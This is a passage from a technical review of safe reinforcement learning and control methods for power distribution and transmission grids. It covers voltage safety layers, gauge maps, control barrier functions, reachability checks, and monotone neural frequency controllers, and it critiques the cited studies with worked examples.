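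*DistFlow Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Voltage Magnitude Regulation in Distribution Networks* (Hou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a known linear model, but its controller adjusts active power. Each node of a simulated residential network can raise or lower its consumption by up to 50 kW, using equipment such as batteries and electric vehicles. The controller must keep voltages within the usual 5% band with as little adjustment as possible.

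Hou and colleagues compared this controller, which uses a known model, with four standard algorithms trained with a penalty for violations and a fifth whose safety layer had been learned from random actions. Their controller had no violations in training or on 30 unseen test days, while all the others still had violations after 1,000 training episodes. On the test days, the best penalty-trained policy broke the limits in about 14 time steps. Its operating cost differed by 35.9% from that of an optimiser with a perfect forecast, compared with 11.6% for Hou and colleagues' controller, so the layer improved cost as well as safety. The algorithm with the learned layer had fewer violations early in training but later performed worse than the same algorithm without a layer. Hou and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate predictions, which pushed actions in the wrong direction and corrupted the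 policy's training data.

The physics-based approach uses the power-flow equations to calculate how the voltages respond. Kou and co-authors (2020) used it in *Safe deep reinforcement learning-based constrained optimal control scheme for active distribution networks*. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Safety Layer for Active Voltage Control* (Shi, Feng and colleagues, 2023) notes that this method needs the grid's topology and device parameters and relies on a single central controller. *SAVER* adds that Kou and co-authors' projection works only if a single bus reaches its voltage limit. In the two-bus example, such a projection would leave one voltage too high.

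*Physics-Shielded Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Active Voltage Control* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combines physics-based protection with several cooperating controllers, for grids with solar panels and batteries. Batteries let a controller also change active power. In the linear model, this moves part of Rp from the fixed term v̂ into the decision, so the controller has more ways to correct a voltage.

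Shi and colleagues need no network model. They let a random policy act in a simulator and train a neural network on the results, so that it predicts every bus voltage one step later from the present measurements and actions. When the network predicts a violation, the layer calculates how each predicted voltage would change with each action, by differentiating the network at the proposed action. If J is the matrix of these sensitivities and v̂ₜ₊₁ the vector of predicted voltages, the layer looks for the smallest correction Δa that satisfies

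0.95 + δ ≤ v̂ₜ₊₁ + JΔa ≤ 1.05 − δ,

where δ is a safety margin. The sensitivities are accurate only near the proposed action, so the method works best when small corrections are enough. Shi and colleagues expect this to be the usual case, because in their simulator voltages drift slowly across the limits instead of jumping.

With the layer, every bus voltage on a 33-bus grid was within its limits in about 95% of time steps in almost every month, which none of the policies without a layer achieved. On a 322-bus grid, the share was about 80% between May and August, when strong sunshine made control hardest. This was a large improvement over the policies without a layer, which did very poorly in those months, but at least one voltage was still outside its limits about a fifth of the time.

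*Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) also learns to predict the voltages at all buses without knowing the network, and then projects the actions. It notes that further predictors could cover other limits, such as those on line currents.

Learned layers helped in one study and did harm in another. The layer that failed was linear, while Shi and colleagues recalculate the sensitivities from a nonlinear network at each step. The studies also used different grids and measures. Hou and colleagues show that a layer with the correct network parameters can greatly outperform a poorly trained one. However, they gave their layer the exact parameters of the simulated network, which a utility with outdated records would not have. *SAVER* suggests estimating the parameters from measurements, but leaves to future work how far to tighten the limits to allow for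 estimation errors.

### The gauge map: safe actions without a projection

A solution time of 19 milliseconds is short compared with a six-second control interval, but frequency controllers may have to act much faster. *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (Tabas and Zhang, 2021) replaces the optimisation with a formula that converts any output of the neural network directly into a safe action.

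Because frequency has momentum, a one-step test can run into dead ends here, as it did with line switching. Tabas and Zhang therefore start with a linear model of the grid,

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + Edₜ,

where x contains the rotor angles and frequency deviations of all generators, u is the power from controllable inverters, and d is the disturbance from loads and uncontrolled renewable sources. The matrices A, B and E are known, and d can take any value inside a known bounded set D. Before training, an algorithm finds a simple controller u = Kx and a set S of states within the limits, such that this controller keeps the state in S whatever the disturbance does. S is thus forward invariant under the linear controller. It is also a polytope, a region with flat faces.

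The safe actions in state x are those that keep the next state in S for every disturbance in D:

Ω(x) = { u within the inverters' limits : Ax + Bu + Ed ∈ S for all d ∈ D }

Each face of S gives a linear condition on u, tightened by the worst disturbance in that direction. The linear controller's action Kx always satisfies these conditions. A policy that chooses from Ω(x) at every step therefore keeps the state in S, much as a full shield keeps a system in its winning region.

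A neural network cannot easily restrict its output to Ω(x), whose shape changes with the state. But it is simple to restrict every output to the range from −1 to 1, which makes the set of possible outputs a cube. The gauge map stretches or shrinks this cube, direction by direction, until it matches the set of safe actions. If z is the network's output, the action is

u = Kx + (‖z‖∞ / γ(z)) z

The norm ‖z‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the components of z, and measures how far z lies from the centre of the cube towards its surface. The gauge function γ(z) measures how far z lies from the origin towards the boundary of the set of safe actions, once that set is shifted to put Kx at the origin. It equals 1 on the boundary and 0.5 halfway to it. If the shifted set is a polytope defined by inequalities fᵢᵀw ≤ gᵢ, γ(z) is the largest of the ratios fᵢᵀz / gᵢ. An output of zero gives the action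 Kx.

In the single-bus voltage example, if the inverter's range is −0.5 to 0.5 p.u., its safe actions run from −0.5 to −0.2. If the linear controller's action is −0.3, the safe set extends 0.2 below it and 0.1 above it. A network output of 0.5 then moves the action halfway to the upper boundary, to −0.25, and an output of −0.5 moves it halfway to the lower boundary, to −0.4. Projection sends every proposed action above −0.2 to −0.2, whereas the gauge map assigns each output its own safe action. Tabas and Zhang point out that this makes it easier to explore the interior of the safe set during training.

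Tabas and Zhang tested the method on a simulated grid with nine buses, three generators, three controllable inverters and three uncontrolled loads. The controller acted every 0.05 seconds and trained for 200 episodes of five seconds each. Rotor angles could deviate by at most 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. For comparison, they trained another policy with the same algorithm and a penalty for violations, tuning the penalty's weight by hand.

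The penalty-trained policy repeatedly exceeded the angle limit early in training. It later learned to respect the limit, but still exceeded it in a test after training. The policy with the gauge map respected the limit throughout training and in that test, under the same initial conditions and disturbances. It also had lower costs than the linear controller, which offered the same safety guarantee.

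Tabas and Zhang illustrate the comparison with example runs and do not report how often the penalty-trained policy failed. The simulated grid followed the same linear equations as the proof, and its disturbances came from the set D. The theorem predicts no violations under these conditions, so the test provides little evidence about a grid that behaves differently. Tabas and Zhang suggest treating linearisation and parameter errors as additional disturbances. This would extend the proof to the real grid if the bounds on those errors were correct, but larger disturbances mean a smaller set S, or none at all. They leave changes in the grid's topology to future work.

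### What a one-step projection guarantees

If a layer predicts every voltage to within e p.u. and tightens both limits by e, the true voltages stay within the original limits at every step where its optimization problem has a solution. As with a shield, this guarantee holds for any policy, trained or untrained. It covers only the voltages after the grid has settled following the action. Guarantees about what happens between control steps require conditions on the dynamics over time.

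Without the margin e, the error of the linear model can turn a predicted success into a violation. Take one line with resistance r = 0.05 and reactance x = 0.05, connected to a substation at 1 p.u. The exact voltage at its far end satisfies

v² = 1 + 2(rp + xq) − (r² + x²)(p² + q²)/v²

The linear model overestimates voltage because it drops the last term, which always lowers the voltage. This makes the layer too cautious about high voltages and not cautious enough about low ones. An active power injection of p = 1.2 gives v̂ = 1.06, as in the single-bus example. With q = −0.2, the linear model predicts 1.050 p.u., while the exact value is 1.046 p.u., so the error is on the safe side. When heavy evening demand gives p = −1.2 and v̂ = 0.94, the layer injects q = 0.2 p.u. to reach a predicted 0.950 p.u., but the exact voltage is 0.944 p.u., which is below the limit.

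Hou and colleagues tested a safety margin by tightening both the upper and lower limits on the squared voltage. Their test day had severe undervoltage in the afternoon and at night, and undervoltage is the case in which the linear model errs on the unsafe side. The controller violated limits during training with a margin of 0.001, but not with 0.002 or 0.005. Near the lower limit, 0.002 on the squared voltage corresponds to only about 0.001 p.u. of voltage. Hou and colleagues write that the margin should come from the linear model's largest error, but trying values on one simulated network does not establish that maximum. Another network, or heavier loads on the same one, may need a larger margin.

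Missing or outdated measurements also cause errors, even if the network model is exact. The term v̂ depends on the active power at every bus. If clouds clear just after the layer measures v̂ = 1.06, the true value may be 1.07 by the time the inverter acts, and absorbing 0.2 p.u. then leaves the voltage at 1.06 p.u. A controller that updates every six seconds limits this error far better than one that updates every fifteen minutes, the time resolution of the data Hou and colleagues use.

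The layer of Shi and colleagues needs measurements from the whole grid, but each inverter normally receives data only from its own zone, and those data contain sensor errors. They tried two ways to do without the layer after training. One penalises the policy during training for differing from the layer's corrected actions. The other trains a second, small network to imitate the corrections from local measurements. On the 33-bus and 141-bus grids, both methods kept voltages within limits more often than the layer did, while on the 322-bus grid the layer did better. Without the layer, nothing checks an action before the inverter carries it out, so these policies have no safety guarantee.

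## Barrier functions that keep frequency and voltage within limits over time

A safety layer for voltage can check where the grid will settle after an action. Frequency takes seconds to settle and may leave its band before it does. A barrier filter therefore restricts how fast the grid may approach a limit, more strictly as the grid gets closer. Like a safety layer, the filter makes the smallest change to the proposed action that meets its condition, usually by solving a quadratic program. But its condition applies at every moment, so it can protect the grid throughout a disturbance.

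### A filter for a frequency band

Let x be the frequency deviation in hertz, with a limit of 0.5 Hz in either direction. A suitable barrier function is h = 0.25 − x², which is zero at both limits and negative beyond them. With α(h) = h, the filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −h.

If this holds at every moment, h never falls below h(0)e⁻ᵗ. That value approaches zero but never reaches it, so a frequency that starts inside the band stays inside.

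To turn this into a condition on the action, the filter needs a model. Take a grid with a single frequency:

2(dx/dt) = d − x + u

Here d is the power imbalance, and u is the extra power from an inverter. A positive u raises the frequency, unlike uᵢ in the swing equation above, which stood for a reduction in power. The units are such that a lasting imbalance of 1 shifts the frequency by 1 Hz. Since dh/dt = −2x(dx/dt), the filter's condition becomes

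−x(d − x + u) ≥ −(0.25 − x²).

Suppose a generator has tripped, d is −0.8, and the frequency is already 0.4 Hz low. Then h is 0.09 and dh/dt is −0.16 + 0.4u, so u must be at least 0.175. If the policy proposes 0.05, h would fall too fast, at a rate of 0.14, so the filter raises the action to 0.175. The filter would leave a proposal of 0.2 unchanged.

For this shortfall and any negative x, the condition simplifies to u ≥ 0.8 − 0.25/|x|. If a policy always proposes 0.05, the filter leaves its action unchanged until the frequency is 0.33 Hz low. As the frequency falls further, the required power rises to 0.3 at the limit, which is enough to stop the fall. With α(h) = 2h, the filter would not change the action until 0.43 Hz, and the required power would then rise more steeply to the same 0.3.

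Like a shield's guarantee, this one applies to any policy, so it can hold during training as well as after deployment. It depends on the model, an accurate value of d, and the inverter's ability to deliver the power.

### Power limits and slack

If the inverter can supply at most 0.1, full output at a deviation of −0.4 Hz gives dh/dt = −0.12. This is below the required minimum of −0.09, so no permitted action satisfies the condition. If the shortfall persists, the frequency deviation moves toward −0.7 Hz even at full output and crosses the limit 0.8 seconds after reaching −0.4 Hz. Choosing α(h) = 2h only delays the problem, because the filter would accept an output of 0.1 at −0.4 Hz but have no acceptable action at −0.44 Hz.

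For a control barrier function, every state must have an available action that satisfies the barrier condition. With the power reserve capped at 0.1, h = 0.25 − x² meets this requirement only for shortfalls of up to 0.6. The size of the reserve therefore determines which disturbances the guarantee covers.

A filter on a real grid has to output something even when no action is good enough. Designers therefore add a slack variable ξ, which measures by how much the filter may miss its condition:

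minimise (u − uπ)² + κξ² over u and ξ, subject to dh/dt ≥ −h − ξ, u ≤ 0.1 and ξ ≥ 0

Here uπ is the policy's proposed action and κ is a large weight that discourages slack. This program always has a solution. In the example, the solution is u = 0.1 with a slack of 0.03, and the program still has a solution as the frequency crosses the limit.

With slack, the filter guarantees only a bound on the violation. If ξ never exceeds some value, h never falls below minus that value. Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Power System CBFs*. In the example, the slack grows to 0.24 as the frequency settles at −0.7 Hz, and the bound then allows deviations of up to 0.7 Hz. An operator who needs to keep deviations within 0.5 Hz cannot rely on this bound without knowing in advance how much slack the filter will use.

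Slack can also reduce safety slightly when it is unnecessary. Without the cap, and with κ = 100, the program returns u = 0.168 instead of the required 0.175, because a small violation gives a lower objective value than the full correction.

Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) simulate the effect of power limits more realistically in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*. Their ideal filter solves a quadratic program for all inverters together, and they prove that it keeps the frequency at every inverter bus within its band if power is unlimited. This filter needs the state of every generator and the size of every load, which no inverter can measure on its own. They therefore derive an approximation that uses only the local frequency and its rate of change. Each inverter increases its correction when the frequency approaches a limit too fast and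 lets the correction fade afterwards.

The approximation was tested on a modified IEEE 39-bus system, a standard model of the New England grid, with five generators and five inverters. The simulation included the fast electrical dynamics that the design model omits. Without the filters, sudden load increases totalling 525 MW made the frequency at several inverter buses fall more than 0.07 Hz below nominal, the limit chosen for the test. With the filters, every inverter bus stayed within the limit. But when the simulation included the inverters' power limits, the filters at two buses commanded more power than was available, and the frequency at one of them fell below the limit.

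Delay can also cause violations. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese found none when the filter's time constant was at most about 0.012 seconds. Above that, violations appeared and grew, and they appeared earlier in the detailed simulation than in the simplified model. Noise limits how much a designer can reduce delay, because calculating a rate of change from a noisy frequency signal amplifies the noise, and smoothing the signal adds delay. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) therefore recommends designing the frequency measurement, the derivative estimate and the filter together.

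### Voltage and the network equations

A frequency barrier is fairly straightforward to build because the swing equation gives the frequency's rate of change. Standard grid models determine bus voltages from the power balance at every bus, given the state of the generators and loads, and have no equation for the voltages' rate of change. Models for frequency control usually eliminate the balance equations to save computation. This also removes the voltages from the model, so a barrier built on it cannot keep them within limits.

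Albustami and colleagues keep the equations. Let x now stand for all quantities with dynamics of their own, such as rotor speeds, and y for those that the network determines at each instant, such as bus voltages. With w for the loads and u for the commands that the filter can change, the model is

dx/dt = f(x, y, w) + B(x, y, w)u

0 = g(x, y, w)

Any change in x forces a change in y that keeps g at zero. The framework accounts for this with a projected gradient, which measures how h responds to x once y has adjusted:

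p = ∂h/∂x − (∂h/∂y)(∂g/∂y)⁻¹(∂g/∂x)

The rate of change of h is then p · dx/dt, plus a term for changes in load.

A small example shows why the ordinary gradient is not enough. Suppose a bus voltage is v = 0.4 + 0.6e − 0.1w, where e is the internal voltage of a nearby generator and w is the load. The barrier function for the usual band, h = (v − 0.95)(1.05 − v), doesn't contain e, so its ordinary derivative with respect to e is zero, as if the generator could not help. The projected gradient includes the effect of e on v, and at v = 0.96 it is 0.08 × 0.6 = 0.048. If the load grows by 0.5 per second, that growth alone lowers h by 0.004 per second. With h = 0.0009 and α(h) = h, the generator's internal voltage must rise by at least 0.065 per second to satisfy the barrier condition.

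In practice a controller cannot set that rate directly. Its command goes to the exciter, the device that regulates the generator's field, and passes through several delays before it affects the voltage. It therefore appears only after several differentiations of h. Albustami and colleagues handle this with a chain of conditions:

ψ₀ = h, and ψₖ = dψₖ₋₁/dt + αₖ(ψₖ₋₁) for k = 1, …, r

The number r is the order of the lowest derivative of h in which the command appears. The filter enforces ψᵣ ≥ 0, which keeps ψᵣ₋₁ non-negative, which in turn keeps ψᵣ₋₂ non-negative, and so on down to h. This requires all these quantities except ψᵣ to be non-negative at the start. For example, h could be the distance to a lower frequency limit of −0.5 Hz, with α₁(h) = h. If the frequency starts 0.4 Hz low and is falling by 0.3 Hz per second, ψ₁ is −0.2, so the theorem does not apply even though the frequency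 is still within its band.

A grid at equilibrium within its limits meets the starting conditions because nothing is changing. These conditions continue to hold only if the loads change smoothly enough. A sudden loss of generation instantly changes how fast the frequency falls and can make ψ₁ negative before the filter can respond.

The way the simulated exciters and governors receive commands would make the condition depend on the command's rate of change. Albustami and colleagues therefore add a short lag in front of each device, 0.02 seconds for voltage commands and 0.05 seconds for frequency commands. The theorem covers the grid with these lags, for which r is 3 for frequency, 4 for voltage on the smaller test grid and 5 for voltage on the larger one.

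At each control step the filter solves

minimise ‖u − uπ‖² + κ‖ξ‖², subject to ψᵣ ≥ −ξⱼ for each barrier j, ξ ≥ 0 and the limits on u

Each condition includes an allowance for the fastest load change the designer considers possible. Before relying on the filter, a designer can test whether a condition is achievable by inserting the most helpful permitted command. In the frequency example, this calculation gave −0.12 against a required −0.09. The test covers one barrier at a time, so it can miss cases where two limits require conflicting commands.

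The filter requires measurements or estimates of the full grid state, the loads, and the loads' derivatives, up to the fourth derivative when r is 5. The simulations do not test the effect of errors in these estimates.

### Simulations on two test grids

Albustami and colleagues tested the filter on the four-generator Kundur two-area system and the ten-generator IEEE 39-bus system, with limits of 0.05 p.u. for voltage and 0.5 Hz for frequency. The largest deviations, listed below, are converted from the reported barrier values using a nominal frequency of 60 Hz.

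| Grid and disturbance | Protected quantity | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kundur, load rises 5% | Voltage | 0.043 p.u. | 0.028 p.u. |
| Kundur, generator trips | Frequency | 0.66 Hz | 0.62 Hz |
| Kundur, load rises 5% | Voltage and frequency | 0.095 p.u. | 0.034 p.u. |
| 39-bus, generator trips | Frequency | 0.25 Hz | 0.09 Hz |
| 39-bus, load rises 15% | Voltage | 0.159 p.u. | 0.081 p.u. |
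| 39-bus, load rises 20% | Voltage | Collapse after 2.61 s | 0.091 p.u. |

The most informative tests are the two large load increases on the 39-bus grid. The filter roughly halved the voltage deviation in one and prevented a collapse in the other, but voltages left the band in both. The largest reported command corresponds to all ten generators' voltage commands being at their limits, so the filter could not act more strongly. Albustami and colleagues describe these results as best effort, since the theorem does not apply when the filter needs slack.

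The filter turned a violation into compliance in only one of the six cases, the Kundur case with both voltage and frequency barriers. Even in that case, it used slack during part of the load increase, so the theorem does not explain the outcome.

Some of the comparisons are also hard to interpret. The paper specifies the same 5% load increase for both Kundur voltage cases, yet the grid without a filter stays within the band in one and leaves it in the other. In the 39-bus generator trip, the runs with and without the filter have different worst deviations, even though the filter issued no commands. The paper explains neither discrepancy, so small differences between runs may not be due to the filter.

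The theory applies only to smooth operation between switching events. Real controllers contain limiters, which stop a signal abruptly at a maximum, and deadbands, which are input ranges where a device does not respond. Albustami and colleagues designed their scenarios to avoid both. They treated a generator trip as two smooth periods and switched the filter to a new model at the moment of the trip. A filter on a real grid would first have to detect the trip.

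The filter protected voltage at only seven of the 39 buses. Buses without a generator had no local device for the filter to command, and some generator buses started outside the voltage band. The computation fit within the 20-millisecond control step on average, but in the most severe case it took 87 milliseconds for one step. An attempt to build the filter for a 140-bus grid did not finish in a practical time.

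No case involved a learned controller. The framework allows one to propose the action, provided that its output does not change too abruptly with the state, but the simulations used conventional exciters, governors and stabilisers. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese likewise added their filter to droop control. In principle, a barrier guarantee does not depend on the source of the proposed action. The source could affect how often the filter intervenes and how often it runs out of power, but neither paper tests this.

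### The offline reachability check

Reachability analysis calculates a region that contains every state the grid could reach over a given period from a set of starting states and disturbances, whereas a simulation follows one disturbance at a time. If the region lies entirely within the limits, the grid is certified safe for that period. If part of it lies outside, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated region also includes states the grid cannot reach.

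Albustami and colleagues represent the region as a zonotope, a symmetric shape with flat faces. A computer can efficiently calculate how a zonotope changes over time. At each step they enlarge it to cover approximation errors. Calculating each 0.02-second step takes about four seconds on the 39-bus grid, which is too slow for live operation, so they run the calculation in advance.

The original set of possible disturbances turned out to be unusable. It limited how fast the load and its derivatives could change, but a load changing at the permitted extreme for 1.5 seconds would grow to thousands of times its normal size. The certificate therefore covers a narrower set, in which the load stays within 1% of a planned course.

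One certificate covers the Kundur grid, where the four generator voltages stay at least 0.013 p.u. inside their limits for 1.5 seconds while the load rises by 2%. The other covers the 39-bus grid, where all ten generator frequencies stay at least 0.4 Hz inside their limits for 2.5 seconds after a similar increase. In each case, 50 randomly chosen simulations also remained inside the calculated region.

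These certificates provide little evidence about whether the barrier filter works. The software assumes either that the filter does nothing or that it may issue any command within its limits. The first assumption certifies the grid without intervention, and the second would certify any controller with the same command limits, including one that chose commands at random. A 2% load increase is also an easy test, because the Kundur grid stayed within its voltage band without the filter in one of the simulated cases with a 5% increase.

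To show that the filter itself provides safety, a certificate would have to cover a disturbance that would break the limits without the filter, and use the barrier condition to rule out the dangerous trajectories. However, the second representation has one practical advantage for learned controllers. It covers every command within the limits, so a certificate based on it would hold for any policy behind the filter.

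### Emergency load shedding and barriers in the reward

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States applied barrier functions to a learned controller for emergency load shedding after a short circuit. Once protection clears the fault, bus voltages must recover to 0.8 p.u. within 0.33 seconds, 0.9 within 0.5 seconds and 0.95 within 1.5 seconds.

Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*, use the function

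B = Σᵢ 1/(Vᵢ − Vlim)²,

where Vᵢ is the voltage at bus i and Vlim is the limit that applies at that moment. They multiply B by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. The trained policy then sends its actions directly to the grid, and nothing checks or corrects them. The barrier is therefore only a steep penalty. It is not a control barrier function, and it does not act as a filter.

The training method, augmented random search, makes random changes to the network's weights, simulates the resulting policies and moves the weights towards the changes that earned more reward. Vu and colleagues argue that the voltages stay within their limits with probability one, even during training, because the reward would become infinitely negative if a voltage reached its limit, and a search for higher rewards avoids this.

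The argument fails because B is infinite only exactly at the limit. A simulation moves in steps, so a voltage can be 0.96 at one step and 0.94 at the next without being evaluated at 0.95. The limit also jumps at 0.33 seconds, so a voltage of 0.78 is acceptable just before then and a violation just after. B also shrinks as the voltage falls further below the limit. With a limit of 0.95, B is 10,000 for a voltage of 0.94 but only 100 for 0.85, the same as for a healthy 1.05. Other parts of the reward penalise low voltages, but they are ordinary penalties.

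Violations during training are also likely in practice. Without load shedding, the voltages after one of the training faults largely violate the recovery requirement. Training starts from small random weights, and nothing prevents an early policy from failing in the same way. The method therefore does not guarantee safety while a controller learns on a live grid.

An earlier method from the same group gives the safety term an adjustable weight, λ. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) defines a function that is positive when all voltages meet the requirement, multiplies it by λ, and adds the result to the reward. After each round of training, λ doubles if any simulation violated the requirement and halves if none did. The underlying constraint applies only to an average, so it allows individual violations. After ten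 rounds without a violation, λ is less than a thousandth of its earlier value, so the safety term may have little influence until violations return.

The group tested both methods on the 39-bus system. The policies received the voltages at four buses as input and could shed up to 20% of the initial load at each of three buses per step. Training used nine scenarios, with a fault at one of three buses lasting 0, 0.15 or 0.28 seconds. In one of these scenarios, a 0.15-second fault at bus 4, the policy trained without a safety term failed to restore the voltage to 0.9 p.u. by the deadline at three buses, and to 0.95 p.u. by the deadline at two. With either safety term, all four observed voltages recovered in time.

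The group also tested a fault at bus 7, which was not in the training set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) presents both methods together and reports that they handled this fault well too. The evidence is voltage curves for individual faults. None of the three papers reports a violation rate over many faults or how much load each policy shed, so the safer policies may simply have disconnected more customers.

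These results suggest that a steeper penalty can produce a better policy, at least on the faults tested, but they give no guarantee for other faults. A filter that checked each shedding command could in principle add one. The theorem of Albustami and colleagues would not provide it, because it requires the grid to start inside its limits and does not cover recovery from outside them. A severe short circuit can push voltages far below any normal limit before the controller can act.

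## Frequency controllers whose structure makes them stable

A barrier filter corrects a policy from outside, which requires knowing the power imbalance and having enough power available. Cui and colleagues instead restrict the policy itself. Each inverter measures only the frequency at its own bus, and its neural network can represent only functions that pass through zero and never decrease as the frequency rises. Every such monotone controller stabilises the grid model of the first section, so training can optimise performance without losing stability. The guarantee does not extend to keeping the frequency within limits.

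### The proof for one generator

Suppose one line connects a generator to a grid so large that its frequency stays at the nominal value. Let θ be the generator's angle relative to that grid and ω its frequency deviation in radians per second. The swing equation becomes

dθ/dt = ω

M dω/dt = p − Dω − u(ω) − B sin θ

At the equilibrium, ω is zero, the controller does nothing, and the line carries away all the power the generator injects, so B sin θ* = p. The Lyapunov function is the energy relative to this state:

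V = ½Mω² + B(cos θ* − cos θ) − p(θ − θ*)

The first term is the kinetic energy of the rotating mass. The other two form a potential energy that grows as the angle moves away from θ*, much as a ball gains potential energy when it rolls up the side of a bowl. Differentiating V gives

dV/dt = Mω(dω/dt) + (B sin θ − p)ω.

By the swing equation, the first term equals ω(p − Dω − u(ω) − B sin θ). The parts with p and B sin θ cancel, which leaves

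dV/dt = −Dω² − ωu(ω).

If u(ω) always has the same sign as ω, the product ωu(ω) is never negative, so the controller can only remove energy.

V stops falling whenever ω passes through zero, even if the angle is still away from its equilibrium value. In that case p and B sin θ do not balance, so the frequency starts to change again and V resumes falling. By LaSalle's invariance principle, a standard theorem, the generator therefore reaches its equilibrium if it starts close enough.

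### Many generators

For a whole grid, V adds up the kinetic energies of all generators and the potential energies of all lines. The line terms cancel again because all the power that enters a line at one end leaves it at the other, which is not true of lines with resistance. After a lasting imbalance, the generators settle at a common frequency deviation ω*, which is usually not zero. The energy then changes at the rate

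dV/dt = −Σᵢ Dᵢ(ωᵢ − ω*)² − Σᵢ (ωᵢ − ω*)(uᵢ(ωᵢ) − uᵢ(ω*)).

The second sum must be non-negative for whatever ω* a disturbance produces. This holds if each uᵢ never decreases as ωᵢ increases, but uᵢ having the same sign as ωᵢ is no longer enough.

A controller that is not monotone can create an unstable balance point, even if its output always has the right sign. Take an isolated grid with a single frequency and damping D = 1, and a controller whose output rises to 0.3 at a deviation of 0.2 and then falls to 0.1 at a deviation of 0.3. With a power surplus of 0.45, the grid is in balance at a deviation of 0.25, where damping absorbs 0.25 and the controller absorbs 0.2. If the deviation rises to 0.26, they absorb only 0.26 + 0.18 = 0.44, so the frequency keeps rising. The grid has another balance point at 0.18, and where it ends up depends on where it starts. Cui and colleagues prove that if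 the power-flow equations have a solution, a grid with monotone controllers has only one equilibrium with angle differences below 90 degrees.

The condition on the controller contains no inertia, damping or line parameters, so a controller trained with the wrong values may perform poorly but still stabilises any grid that obeys the same equations and has a suitable equilibrium. The proof also holds when inverter power is limited. If an inverter can supply at most 0.1, its output stays flat beyond that point, which still counts as non-decreasing. By contrast, the barrier filters lost their guarantee when the inverters ran out of power. The monotone controller can keep its guarantee because it guarantees only that the grid settles, possibly at an unacceptable frequency.

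Cui and colleagues go further and claim exponential stability, meaning that V shrinks at least in proportion to its size. To prove this, they add to V a small multiple ε of a term that combines power-flow errors with frequency errors. The proof relies on the claim that, for small enough ε, the controller's contribution to dV/dt is never positive. For a fixed ε, this is false in some states. In the one-generator case, the contribution is −(ω + εe)u(ω), where e = B sin θ − p is the power-flow error. If ε = 0.1, e = 0.1 and ω = −0.005, then ω + εe is positive and u(ω) is negative, so the controller raises V slightly.

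The gap can be repaired if the slope of every controller has an upper bound, because the damping and power-flow terms then outweigh the unwanted contribution once ε is small enough. Any network of the kind described below has such a bound if its weights are finite. The simpler energy argument avoids the problem, but it gives no estimate of how quickly the grid settles.

### Networks that cannot decrease

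The controller is a neural network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For positive frequency deviations, the network computes

f(ω) = Σⱼ qⱼ max(ω − bⱼ, 0), with 0 = b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ b₃ ≤ …

As ω increases past each breakpoint bⱼ, another unit activates. The function f is therefore piecewise linear, and the slope of each piece is the sum of the weights of the active units. The network is monotone if none of these sums is negative.

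For example, breakpoints of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 with weights of 2, −1.5 and 3 give slopes of 2, 0.5 and 3.5, so the function keeps rising even though one weight is negative. Its value is 0.2 at a deviation of 0.1, 0.25 at 0.2 and 0.6 at 0.3. A controller with this shape responds to small deviations, increases its response only slowly through the middle range and reacts strongly to large deviations, which linear droop cannot do.

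Training the weights directly could push a running sum of them below zero, so Cui and colleagues train the slopes instead. They make each slope and each gap between breakpoints non-negative by construction, and compute each weight as the difference between two successive slopes. A second stack of units handles negative deviations in the same way, and a final step clips the output to the inverter's power limits. The controller therefore stays monotone throughout training.

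With enough units, such a network can approximate, to any desired accuracy, any bounded monotone function that passes through zero and has a bounded slope. The construction therefore excludes no useful monotone controller, but it does exclude some non-monotone controllers that would be stable, since the grid's own damping can compensate for a controller that decreases slightly.

### The region of attraction

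Cui and colleagues claim a region of attraction that limits the angle differences between connected buses to 90 degrees but does not limit the frequencies. This cannot be right, because a generator turning fast enough will swing past 90 degrees from any starting angle.

In the one-generator case with B = 1, p = 0.5, M = 0.2 and damping D = 0.1, the equilibrium angle is 30 degrees. If the generator starts at that angle but 5 rad/s (0.8 Hz) too fast, its kinetic energy is ½ × 0.2 × 5² = 2.5. At 150 degrees, the line again carries exactly 0.5, but this second equilibrium is unstable. Reaching it raises the potential energy by 0.68. If the controller's output never exceeds 0.2, damping and control together exert at most 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 = 0.7 over a path of 2.09 radians, so they remove at most 1.47. The generator therefore still has kinetic energy left at 150 degrees. Beyond that angle, the line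 carries away less power than the generator injects, which pushes the generator forward until it has slipped a full turn against the grid. In practice, protection equipment would normally disconnect it.

The error is inferring a region of attraction from a decreasing V alone. When V decreases, the state cannot move to a higher value of V, but it can still cross the 90-degree boundary at a lower one. The proof holds only for a level set (the states with V below some value c) that lies entirely inside the 90-degree region. A state that starts in such a set cannot reach the boundary, because V is at least c everywhere on the boundary.

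In the example, the lowest value of V on the boundary occurs at 90 degrees with ω = 0:

c = (cos 30° − cos 90°) − 0.5 × (π/2 − π/6) = 0.866 − 0.524 = 0.342

If the generator starts at its equilibrium angle, all of V is kinetic energy, so the guarantee requires ½ × 0.2 × ω² < 0.342. The initial frequency deviation must therefore be below about 1.85 rad/s, or 0.29 Hz. When the line is more heavily loaded, less energy separates the equilibrium from the boundary, and with p = 0.8 the limit falls to 0.15 Hz.

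These limits are cautious because damping and control remove energy, so the generator may recover from larger deviations. But a stronger controller does not enlarge the certified set, because c depends only on the line and the power it carries. Yuan, Zhao and Cortés, whose later controller is described below, state their stability result for a level set of this kind. For a real grid, an operator would have to compute c from line data and present power flows. The set of disturbances from which the grid provably recovers therefore depends on the grid's parameters, even though the monotone condition does not.

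### The 39-bus experiment

Cui and colleagues trained and tested their controllers on the 39-bus system, reduced mathematically to its ten generators. The training loss adds the largest frequency deviation at each bus to a small multiple of the average squared control power. Each training run simulates two seconds in 200 steps of 0.01 seconds. The algorithm differentiates the loss through every step of the simulated swing equation, so it calculates how each weight affects the loss directly from the grid model instead of estimating it by trial and error.

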